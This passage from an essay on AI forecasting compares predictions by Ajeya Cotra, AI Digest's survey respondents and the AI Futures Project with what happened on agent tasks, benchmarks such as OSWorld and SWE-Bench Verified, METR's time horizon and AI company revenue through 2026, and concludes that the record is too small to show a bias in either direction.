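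In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in AI Digest's survey, forecast on her blog Planned Obsolescence which events an agent could organise by the end of the year. She gave an 80% chance for a child's birthday party with about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and cake, and a 20% chance for a wedding with 100 guests. In August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that the outcome of the party forecast was unclear. All the necessary skills seemed to exist, but she hadn't found an example of an agent doing the whole job. The wedding was "very clearly far" from happening, and she expected poor reliability and judgement to be serious obstacles.

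### Do the errors run one way?

A common view is that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be. Patel has similarly argued that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as pessimists predict. Some of the record supports this view. AI Digest's respondents underestimated progress on OSWorld and Cybench, and the Institute's experts underestimated progress in programming. The "year of the agent" that Tobin predicted came late outside coding, and in July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected.

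But some forecasts were too high. AI Digest's respondents and the AI Futures Project both overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, and the AI Futures Project was also somewhat early on OSWorld. Cotra was too high on most of her benchmark forecasts for 2025, then too low on METR's time horizon for 2026. She had predicted 24 hours by December, which already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. By August she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, mainly because of progress in mathematics. Logistics, the category closest to general computer use, was roughly on schedule.

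Revenue is the clearest counterexample. AI Digest's respondents expected about half of what the three companies were earning at the end of 2025, and Cotra made much the same mistake. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, $6.4 billion, and growth at the top of the range many respondents assumed, the forecast would have been $19.2 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion. People were evidently willing to pay for AI much sooner than even enthusiasts expected. But revenue doesn't measure progress on general agents, because it includes sales of chatbots and programming tools, and because a company can pay for an agent that later disappoints it.

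The record is too small to show a bias in either direction. OSWorld is the only test of general computer use here with scored forecasts, and all of those forecasts concern 2025. The forecasters also weren't independent. Lifland helped write both AI Digest's survey and *AI 2027*, and Cotra answered the survey. If OSWorld's maintainers hadn't revised the test in July 2025, or if Anthropic and OpenAI had released their models a few months later, several of these forecasts would have missed in the same direction for the same reason.
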